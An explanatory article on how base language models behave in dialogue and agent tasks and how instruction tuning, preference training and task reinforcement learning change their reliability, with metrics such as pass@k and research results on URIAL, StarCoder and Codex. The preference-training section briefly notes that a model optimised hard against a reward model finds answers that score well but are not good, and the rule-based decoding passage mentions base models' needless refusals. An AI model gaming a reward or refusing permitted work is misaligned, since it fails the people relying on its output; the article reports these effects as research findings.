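# Base language models in dialogue and agent tasks, and how alignment training changes their reliability

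## Base models, tuning stages and measures of reliability

A base language model is a neural network trained only to continue text. Chat assistants and the software agents that fix code or search the web start out as base models. Developers then put them through further rounds of training, called post-training, before releasing them. Researchers still argue about how much of an assistant's reliability comes from post-training and how much the base model already had. Settling this means comparing models before and after each round, which requires a clear idea of what each round does and what counts as success.

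### Continuing text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by maximising the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over a vast collection of web pages, books and code. To produce text, a program draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

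This objective does not mark a question as a request. On the web, "What is the capital of France?" might be followed by an answer, by more quiz questions, or by a forum poster's explanation of why they are asking. All three are reasonable predictions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the quiz case, where a base model continues by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which might well follow a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests like it. In a dialogue, the model may finish the assistant's line and then write the user's next one, because transcripts contain both speakers.

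A base model can also keep writing after it has given a correct answer. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report the same problem in Codex, a GPT model with heavy additional training on public code. Codex would complete the function they wanted and then start another, so they cut off its output at strings such as the opening of a new function or class.

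In the strict sense, a base model is one that has only been pretrained. A code model is one pretrained mostly on program code, or on program code in addition to other text. Pretraining data now often includes some instruction data, which makes even the strict definition of a base model less clear. Papers also use "base" loosely, sometimes for whatever checkpoint came before the training stage they study, even if that checkpoint had already learned to follow instructions.

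### Instruction tuning and the chat template

The first stage after pretraining is usually instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count. In longer conversations, they train on either the final assistant turn or every assistant turn, so the model is trained to write the assistant's turns but not the user's.

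For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, with about 40 contractors writing the demonstrations. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe by Lambert and colleagues (2024), used around a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

Instruction tuning also teaches a format. A chat template turns a list of messages into one token sequence, with special markers showing who is speaking (a system message with standing instructions, the user, or the assistant) and where each message ends. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates text until it produces the end-of-turn token. The surrounding program then stops generation and waits for the user. A base model has neither an opening marker to show whose turn is next nor a trained way of stopping at the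 end of a turn.

The markers in a chat template have no meaning to a model until it is trained on them. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that two chat models tuned from the same base model may need different formats. PyTorch's documentation recommends a different template for Llama 3 Base than for the instruction-tuned version, because the extra special tokens in the base model are untrained. This complicates comparisons between the two. Using the chat template for both models gives the base model tokens it hasn't learned, while using plain text for the base model means that the prompts differ as well as the training. Studies can at least report the exact input each model received.

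### Preference training

Preference training uses judgements about which of several answers is better, whereas demonstrations show only one acceptable answer. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it has two steps. For the first step, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). The training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function, so a lead of one point corresponds to a preference about 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability for the answer the labeler actually preferred. The rankings are noisy, since the labelers agreed with one another on only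 about 73% of comparisons.

The second step trains the language model against the reward model. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of its answers on a set of prompts. π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers generated by π, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π gives more probability to answers that were improbable under π₀. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β lets the model move further from π₀ to increase its reward. At β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under π₀ incurs a penalty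 of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model that optimises hard enough against it will find answers that score well but aren't good. Ouyang and colleagues also saw performance drop on some public language benchmarks, so in the final version, InstructGPT, they added a third term that rewards predicting ordinary pretraining text.

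Direct preference optimisation (DPO) addresses the same problem by training the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It is simpler to implement, and many open models have used it since late 2023.

InstructGPT also gives an early measure of how much prompting matters in these comparisons. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a good introductory prompt. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the study used the winning one. Prompting alone therefore provided a fair part of the apparent benefit of tuning.

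### Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

In standard preference training, the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The score therefore doesn't reflect any problems the answer causes in later turns.

Task reinforcement learning trains a model on the outcome of whole tasks. Each task has an environment to act in and a way to check the result, such as a code repository with a bug and a suite of tests. The model works through many steps, a check at the end determines whether the task is done, and training makes the actions in successful runs more likely. This does not require anyone to write example solutions, but a single result for fifty actions is a coarse signal, and training can also reinforce useless steps in a successful run.

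This grew out of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which at first mostly used single-turn math problems whose answers a program could check. Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts for that stage. DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that made the method famous, took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown a good deal since.

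That growth affects how post-training should be described. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert thinks this description still fits light tuning but probably not the compute-heavy recipes of the leading laboratories.

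Training is also more complicated in practice than a sequence of three stages. Leading models go through many rounds of training, and several recent ones were made by training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. A comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning may therefore involve more than one change.

### Three kinds of dialogue task

"Can it hold a dialogue?" covers at least three different jobs.

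Open conversation has no fixed goal. The model has to stay coherent and relevant and write only its own turns, and people or other models rate how well it does.

Tracking a request is a narrower task and easier to check. Suppose someone booking a restaurant asks for a table for four on Friday, then changes the number to five and asks for somewhere cheaper. The system has to keep a record of the current party size, day and price range, replacing any old values. A tester can compare this record with the correct values after every turn. *τ-bench* (2024) is a related but more demanding benchmark. Its retail and airline service tasks require the model to talk to a simulated user, consult a database and follow the company's rules.

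An agent acts on something outside the conversation. In the notation of *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the agent at round t has a state sₜ, which is the task plus everything done and seen so far. It chooses an action aₜ, such as a command or a final answer, and receives an observation oₜ, which becomes part of the next state. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a loop of planning, action and feedback. The scaffold is the program around the model that builds each prompt, runs the actions and returns the results. A trajectory is the full record of a run.

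Tests of any of these jobs can also be static or interactive. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates static tests, where the model supplies the next turn of a transcript fixed in advance, from interactive ones, where its reply changes what comes next. In a static test, a mistake in one turn can't affect later turns. A base model may therefore look quite capable when someone else has written every earlier turn well, and much less capable when it has to continue from its own replies.

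### Counting successes

Language models usually sample their output, so the same model can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts does. Chen and colleagues estimate it by running each task n times, with n at least k, counting the c successes, and averaging over tasks the quantity

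1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k runs picked from the n would all be failures. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate p̂ and compute 1 − (1 − p̂)ᵏ, but this is biased, and comes out too low on average.

All-runs success measures how often all k attempts at a task succeed, rather than at least one. *τ-bench* calls it pass^k and estimates it as the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n runs. Some papers instead count the tasks solved in all n runs.

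Suppose a model solves a task in five runs out of ten. Its Pass@1 is 50%. With three attempts, its Pass@3 is 1 − 10/120, about 92%, and the chance that all three succeed is 10/120, about 8%. Average Pass@1 can hide differences in consistency. One model might always solve half its tasks and never solve the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but the chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts, averaged over tasks, is 50% for the first model and about 0.4% for the second.

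Base models can solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran base models as agents eight times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With one scaffold, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base fixed an average of 7.4% of the issues per run (Pass@1) and 24.2% at least once in eight runs (Pass@8), but none in all eight. MiMo-V2.5-Base scored 37.7% and 59.4% on the same measures and fixed 82 issues in all eight runs.

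Post-trained models can still solve a task once without solving it reliably. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of them at least once, the highest share of any model tested, but its estimated chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance, at 47.5%. Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is the relevant measure for someone who can check the results and keep the best. A customer who gets one attempt at changing a flight is better served by a model with a high chance of succeeding every time.

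### Errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because each additional step is another chance to fail. If each step is correct with probability p, the steps are independent, and no error can be repaired, then a task of N steps succeeds with probability pᴺ. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would therefore complete about 55% of 30-step tasks (0.98³⁰).

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length. If p is the accuracy per step, the success rate drops to s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. A model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, or about 69 steps at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can manage. A small gain on a single-step benchmark can thus matter a lot for an agent's performance on long tasks.

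Neither assumption really holds, though. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total as new words arrived, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were near-perfect on the first step, but accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. For Qwen3-32B, the best model tested in this part of the study, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, later accuracy dropped further, so earlier errors made later ones more likely. This also happened in larger models, but not in models that reasoned before answering.

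Recovery, by contrast, makes the formula underestimate reliability, because an agent that notices a failed command and tries another has lost a step but may still finish the task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate how large this effect can be with a toy model that uses invented rates. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of becoming unsalvageable. Without repairs, about 10% of runs are still salvageable after 100 steps. If a run that has gone wrong also has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about 60% are still salvageable.

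*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the idea that errors compound independently across steps as a useful null model, not an established law. The pattern it finds is no less severe. Runs tend either to go fine or to derail completely, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what makes them derail.

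## Prompting an untuned model to hold a conversation

A base model continues whatever document it gets, and that document can be the transcript of a conversation. If the transcript shows an assistant answering one question well, a likely continuation after the next question is another good answer. To chat with a base model, a developer writes such a transcript and stops the output at the end of the assistant's reply.

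### Writing the transcript

Suppose Ana wants to ask an untuned model how to get red wine out of a shirt. The prompt is a transcript that opens with a description such as "This is a conversation between Ana and a patient, knowledgeable assistant." An example exchange follows, in which a line labeled "Ana" asks how long to boil an egg and a line labeled "Assistant" gives the times for a soft yolk and a firm one. Ana's real question comes next, under her name, and the prompt ends with "Assistant:" for the model to complete. As soon as the model starts a new line with Ana's name, the program stops it and deletes the name. When Ana replies, the program adds the model's answer and her reply to the transcript, puts "Assistant:" at the end, and submits the whole text again.

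Each part prevents a particular failure. Without the stop sequence, the string that makes the program halt, the model writes Ana's thanks, makes up her next question and answers it. Without the final label, the model may extend Ana's question or give her a second one. Without any labels, the program has nothing to stop at. Without the example exchange, only the opening sentence indicates how long, careful or polite the answers should be. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) note in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model given a bare question may also repeat the question or add background instead of answering.

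Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) measured how some of these parts of the prompt affect a base model's answers in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 grades answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale from 1 to 10. On the opening questions, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 with no examples and 6.99 with three. Adding a list of rules for the assistant made little difference. Example questions without answers lowered the score to 5.90, and pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered it to 5.04. Answers without their questions scored 6.94, almost as high as full pairs, so the examples seem to work mainly by showing what an answer looks like.

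The untuned model's respectable score without examples depended on the sampling settings, which were to always take the most likely token and penalise repetition. Its scores varied a good deal with these settings, while the tuned version's barely changed.

### The "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) turned Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, into assistants by prompting them with a transcript. Two of the researchers wrote its fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Generation stopped when the model produced "Human:", the label for the user's turns. The prompted models often avoided harmful behavior, even though the prompt never shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request.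 StarCoder's developers later wrote an assistant prompt for their code model, and prompts for agents apply the same idea to commands and their results.

The prompt helped large models more than small ones. On about 200 pairs of better and worse replies, it raised the models' accuracy at choosing the better reply and made accuracy improve faster with model size. Among versions with extra training on code, the prompt made the smaller models worse at Python problems but made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better.

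Contractors also talked to pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest reply at each turn, making about 6,000 comparisons. A prompt with a single example conversation seemed to do worse than the full prompt. Askell and colleagues left out unprompted models because these would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or produced the stop sequence, so the ratings don't measure how much a prompt adds over having none. The ratings also pool early and late turns.

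A prompt of 4,600 words takes up more than half of a context window of 8,192 tokens. To save that space, Askell and colleagues trained the prompt's effect into the model, a method they call context distillation. Let C be the prompt, p₀ the original model and p_θ the model in training. For ordinary texts X from a large corpus, training minimises

KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

so the new model learns to predict without the prompt what the old one predicted with it. Fine-tuning on the prompt's own text would have a different effect. If the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, a model that has just read it expects 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list has no reason to start a new text with 64. Distillation worked about as well as prompting on many of the tests. Contractors preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss.

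The prompt had less effect on whether the models told the truth. They made things up in conversation, although honesty was their best category on the written comparisons. Askell and colleagues also worried that a model imitating a helpful person might imply that it can book a flight.

A base model's assistant is a character that the prompt introduces, and the same model can play others. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how models absorb traits from fictional characters, used one prompt to produce a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and another to produce Fred, who is dismissive and sarcastic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some evidence of where the helpful character comes from. It identified a direction in the internal activations of tuned models that corresponds to acting as the assistant, then pushed two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along that direction while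 they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The models tended to complete them as helpful kinds of people would. The association with being an AI seems to arrive later, in post-training.

### URIAL and the count of changed tokens

Lin and colleagues studied how much of a tuned model's answer the base model would also have chosen. A tuned model answered 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the instruction and the tuned model's answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose next. On average, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were largest near the start of an answer. They were mostly in stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", and in the language of apology and refusal. The two models mostly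 agreed on the words that conveyed facts.

These figures overstate the base model's ability, because it always had the tuned model's text to continue. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", it could write a fluent answer, but without that opening it might have repeated the question. The remaining 7.8% is also about 16 tokens in an answer of 200. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

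Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the missing style with a prompt they called URIAL. It is 1,011 tokens long and contains a general description of the assistant and three fixed examples. The example answers restate the question in a friendly way, go through numbered points and close with a summary. In one example, the user asks for help torturing a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

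GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Meta's tuned chat version averaged 4.47. On two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned versions, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. Lin and colleagues still expected tuning to be necessary for tasks such as coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

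### The second turn

Lin and colleagues extended URIAL to longer conversations by appending the earlier exchanges to the prompt as further examples. They supported this with a case study but reported no multi-turn scores. Zhao and colleagues reported multi-turn scores on MT-Bench for a wider set of models, including the base version of GPT-4.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned version | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned version |
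|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first turn only for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. It lost on the second turn for every model. For GPT-4, the gap grew from one point to four.

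MT-Bench doesn't fully isolate the effect of conversation, since a follow-up may be harder than the question before it. *TurnWise* (2026) addresses this by comparing a model's answer within a conversation to its answer to an equivalent single prompt. The study covers models in general rather than base models, but it supports treating multi-turn ability as separate from single-turn ability.

Some of the second-turn weakness comes from URIAL, whose examples are all single exchanges. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, adding more of these examples raised the first-turn score but lowered the second-turn score. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. It reached 6.71 when they instead kept the single exchanges and added three two-turn examples under a separate heading. On both models they tried, the best prompt closed roughly half of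 the second-turn gap between the base model and its tuned version.

Those tuned versions had received far more training than three examples can convey. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same single-turn examples for both prompting and tuning. With up to about 50 examples, the two methods gave Mistral almost identical first-turn scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best result. Second-turn scores kept improving as tuning data increased, but the base model scored lower with examples in its prompt than without them.

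The training examples behind that last result had no second turn, so they can hardly have taught the model to handle one. The ability presumably came from pretraining, but the same examples in a prompt failed to bring it out. If tuning "only selects" a skill here, it does so in a way that these prompts could not.

### Following instructions after incomplete training

Hewitt and colleagues tested how much of instruction tuning a base model can do without. As a baseline, they tuned Llama-2-7B normally on LIMA, a small curated dataset from 2023 with 1,030 instruction–answer pairs. A judge model then compared the tuned model's answers to single-turn instructions with those of other versions, correcting for length. The untuned base model had a win rate of 2.4% against the tuned one, where 50% would mean they were equally good.

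In their first experiment, they deleted the instructions and trained on the answers alone. Nothing in this training connects an answer to a request, yet the resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons. A further test suggests this worked because the base model could already match answers to instructions. It assigned a higher probability to an instruction's proper answer than to the answer for some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did (77.4%). But it gave still more probability to text that wasn't an answer at all. Zhao and colleagues' finding that example answers work almost as well without their questions fits this explanation.

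Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on one narrow task at a time, with answers that would be wrong for most requests. A model tuned on 571 poems had a win rate of 22.9% in the results table but 23.7% in the paper's introduction. The table lists 23.7% for a model tuned on school math problems. The win rate was 14.6% for recipes and 16.9% for short Python programs. When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry model began an ordinary explanation instead of a poem. The exception was a model tuned on chess game records, which won only 2.1% and wrote almost nothing but more chess.

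The last experiment involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote a small program that scores every possible next token, turned those scores into probabilities, and multiplied them by the base model's:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x)

Here x is the text so far and w is a candidate token. A score of s multiplies a token's weight by eˢ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Hewitt's blog post on the study gives the settings. One rule steadily raises the score of the token that ends the answer from 0 to 15 over 250 tokens, multiplying its weight by about 1,800 at the halfway point. Another subtracts 1.5 from the score of any word already used, which cuts its weight to a little over a fifth. The third applies fixed adjustments to 15 tokens, including formatting symbols and words such as "I" and "should", which the base model tended to use in needless refusals.

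With all the rules applied, the model won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing the rule for ending the answer lowered its win rate to 10.4%, the largest drop from removing any single rule. This fits with how often base models keep generating text after a good answer.

Hidden instruction data in pretraining could explain some of this. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the training experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and answer-only training still won 43.7% of comparisons. The prompts also kept labels for the user and the assistant, but replacing these with the letters A and B made little difference. Quality is a more serious limit. A model that wins 24% of comparisons loses about three in four, and Hewitt and colleagues judged only one of the three sample answers they printed from the rule-based version to be really good. Their experiments show that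 a base model is close to giving a recognisable answer, but that answer may still be poor or incorrect.

### Is alignment training superficial?

The LIMA paper generalized from this closeness to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it what format to use with people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) makes a similarly strong claim, that post-training "in fact does not add much". It cites Lin and colleagues' token counts and evidence that base models can match tuned ones on Pass@k when k is large.

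Much of the early support for the claim came from judges who compared whole answers, and judges can reward style over correctness. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 school math problems. On a math test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the LIMA copy's answers better 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24%. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to thousands.

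*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) found a similar split. On Llama-2-7B, URIAL eliminated toxic output as completely as Meta's chat tuning did. In math, the base model got 3.7% of answers right without URIAL and 4.9% with it, while the chat version got 23.0%. Training only the base model's final layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, to imitate the chat version raised the score to 14.0%, slightly over half of the chat version's gain. In one sample problem, this adjusted model set out the steps properly but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat version got the correct total of 694.

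These results count against the idea that a handful of examples is always enough. Whether they refute the hypothesis depends on its definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task's complexity, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score δ:

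C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program can include a prompt, training data or changes to the weights, and its length is measured in bits. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks once a pretrained model is available. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school math, while none of the three base models in the study reached 30% unaided. This suggests that Llama-2's weak results with URIAL were partly due to that model and that prompt. Higher scores can still require far more information, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this point to reconcile the hypothesis with the finding that reasoning keeps improving with data.

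Under this definition, post-training mostly makes good performance easier to reach. Before post-training, the smaller Olmo3-7B needed an adaptation program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best math score, while afterwards programs longer than about one kilobyte made little difference. The best math score the researchers could get from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training. Both models had seen training data for this test during post-training, which may explain some of the change. The program lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist.

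*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes separating elicitation, which increases the reliability of behavior the base model could already reach, from creation, which extends what it can reach. Supervised tuning or reinforcement learning could do either. Lambert thinks post-training mainly draws out the base model's potential, but he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because the gains go well beyond style. He points to an open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the post-training.

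Prompting can also fail to elicit what a model represents internally, as Laubrock (2026) shows in *Represented but misread*. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even though some statements contained a negation. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed this. The probes also did well at identifying whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made them worse on average.

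Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a model's fine-tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but it began to rank human chat messages as more likely than AI ones to come from an AI.

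## Small code models in dialogue: StarCoder, CodeGen and Codex

Transcript prompts also work, to a degree, on models trained on far more code than conversation. StarCoder is a code model with 15.5 billion parameters, released in 2023 by BigCode, an open research collaboration run by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, found that a conversational prompt turned the model into a "somewhat capable yet brittle technical assistant" without instruction tuning. Other researchers got code models to track what a customer wanted by rewriting the conversation as a programming task.

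### StarCoder as a technical assistant

StarCoder's developers first trained StarCoderBase on a trillion tokens from GitHub, then continued training it on 35 billion tokens of Python. They call the second step fine-tuning, but it used ordinary code rather than instructions and answers, so it was further pretraining.

Three kinds of training data, about 12% of the total, resemble an exchange between people. The largest is GitHub issues (7.1%), threads in which one person reports a problem and others reply. Li and colleagues removed comments by bots, kept mostly threads with at least two participants, and replaced people's names with labels such as "username_0". Commits (4.2%) contain the old code, a short message about the change and the new code, much like an instruction and its result. Notebooks (0.8%) have a written explanation before each block of code and the code's output after it.

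StarCoder's pretraining data included GitHub issues and commits, each formatted with its own template and special markers between the parts. After pretraining, the model therefore had something close to a chat template. Given an issue in which username_0 runs out of memory while training a text classifier, it writes a reply from username_1 suggesting smaller batches. Given a function and the commit message "add type hints to function", it writes the function with type hints.

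The technical assistant used a plain-text transcript instead. StarCoder's developers started with the prompt Askell and colleagues wrote for Anthropic's models and added conversations about programming. In one of these, the user asks for a function that interleaves two lists, then for tests, then for a version that handles lists of different lengths. In another, the assistant asks which character to use to join the names of nested dictionary keys, and the user suggests an underscore. These conversations show the model how to revise its earlier work and ask for missing information, which a single question and answer can't do.

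There is little evidence that this worked. Li and colleagues describe "preliminary explorations", with three sample replies and no scores. They warn that the assistant sometimes proposes wrong solutions, gets facts wrong and makes offensive comments. In two of the three samples, StarCoder didn't do what the user asked. One user wanted a function that gives today's date, and StarCoder wrote a short script with no function in it. When asked to list the primes between 20 and 30, it wrote a program to find them instead of listing 23 and 29.

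### Dialogue as a series of database queries

MultiWOZ is the usual test of how well a system tracks a customer's request. It contains more than 10,000 written dialogues in which people look for hotels, restaurants, trains, taxis and attractions. After each user turn, the system must produce the dialogue state, a list of slots (such as restaurant-food) and their current values.

*In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Dialogue State Tracking* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) turns dialogue state tracking into a task of writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The prompt for its method, IC-DST, first describes each domain as a database table, with a column for every slot and some example rows. It then gives several labelled turns from other dialogues, which a separate search model picks for their similarity to the current turn. Finally, it gives the dialogue state before the current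 turn, the system's last message and the user's reply, and the model completes a query.

Suppose a diner has asked for a Catalan restaurant in the centre of town, so the state is food: Catalan, area: centre. The system can't find one, and the diner says, "How about French food?" The model should write:

SELECT * FROM restaurant WHERE food = french;

IC-DST uses this query only to record what changed. If the query were run as written, it would find French restaurants anywhere in town. Instead, a program copies the old state and replaces Catalan with French. The new state is food: French, area: centre, although nobody mentioned the area in this turn.

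The program therefore stores most of the information from earlier turns. In a test on 100 dialogues, Codex scored 58.7% when given the old state plus the latest exchange, 55.8% when given the latest exchange alone, and 52.0% when given the whole conversation. The whole-conversation score may be lower partly because long conversations had to be cut to fit the prompt.

These percentages are joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which the predicted state is exactly right across every slot and domain. This is a harsh measure, because a model that misses the area in the first turn will get every later state wrong until something corrects the error, even if it handles the switch to French food correctly. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy on each turn's changes stayed high throughout a dialogue, while accuracy on the full state declined.

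The table gives joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ 2.4, a corrected version of the test, with different shares of the 8,438 training dialogues. The first three models were not fine-tuned, so more labelled data only gave them more examples to choose from. DS2-T5, the strongest fine-tuned model when training data was limited, was trained to write summaries from which a program recovers the dialogue state.

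| Model | 1% of data | 5% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 17.36 | 29.62 | 34.38 | 45.32 |
| CodeGen 2.7B | 21.87 | 33.16 | 37.45 | 45.71 |
| Codex | 48.35 | 55.43 | 56.88 | 62.43 |
| DS2-T5 (fine-tuned) | 36.76 | 49.89 | 51.05 | 57.85 |

With about 80 labelled dialogues, Codex beat DS2-T5 by almost 12 points. The two small models, GPT-Neo from the open-source group EleutherAI and CodeGen from Salesforce, lost to it at every data size. Trained on all the data, a more specialised system had already reached 73.62%, well above Codex.

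Codex was larger than the small models, but it also had different training data and a longer context window, which could also explain part of the gap. The version tested was code-davinci-002, a later and larger model than the 2021 versions. It is often said to have 175 billion parameters, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. Its context window had room for ten examples, against five for GPT-Neo. CodeGen's lead over GPT-Neo is less certain because their scores overlap slightly. With 1% of the data, GPT-Neo's three runs scored between 14.3% and 19.3%, and CodeGen's between 19.2% and 23.3%.

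All three models did better when they wrote SQL. When Hu and colleagues asked for a plain list of slots and values instead, using 5% of the data, GPT-Neo's score fell from 33.2% to 10.7%, CodeGen's from 30.6% to 17.6%, and Codex's from 58.7% to 49.1%. A small model that seems almost unable to follow a dialogue can do much better when it answers in a format it saw often in pretraining.

The choice of examples mattered even more. Codex scored 29.8% with random examples and 58.7% with examples chosen by the trained search model. Copying the answer from the closest example scored 16.3%, so Codex was doing more than copying. But it could still follow an example too closely. In one dialogue, the user asked for the address of a boating company, the Cambridge Punter, and added that they needed a cheap place to stay. The closest example concerned only the Cambridge Punter, and Codex recorded the company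 but left out the hotel.

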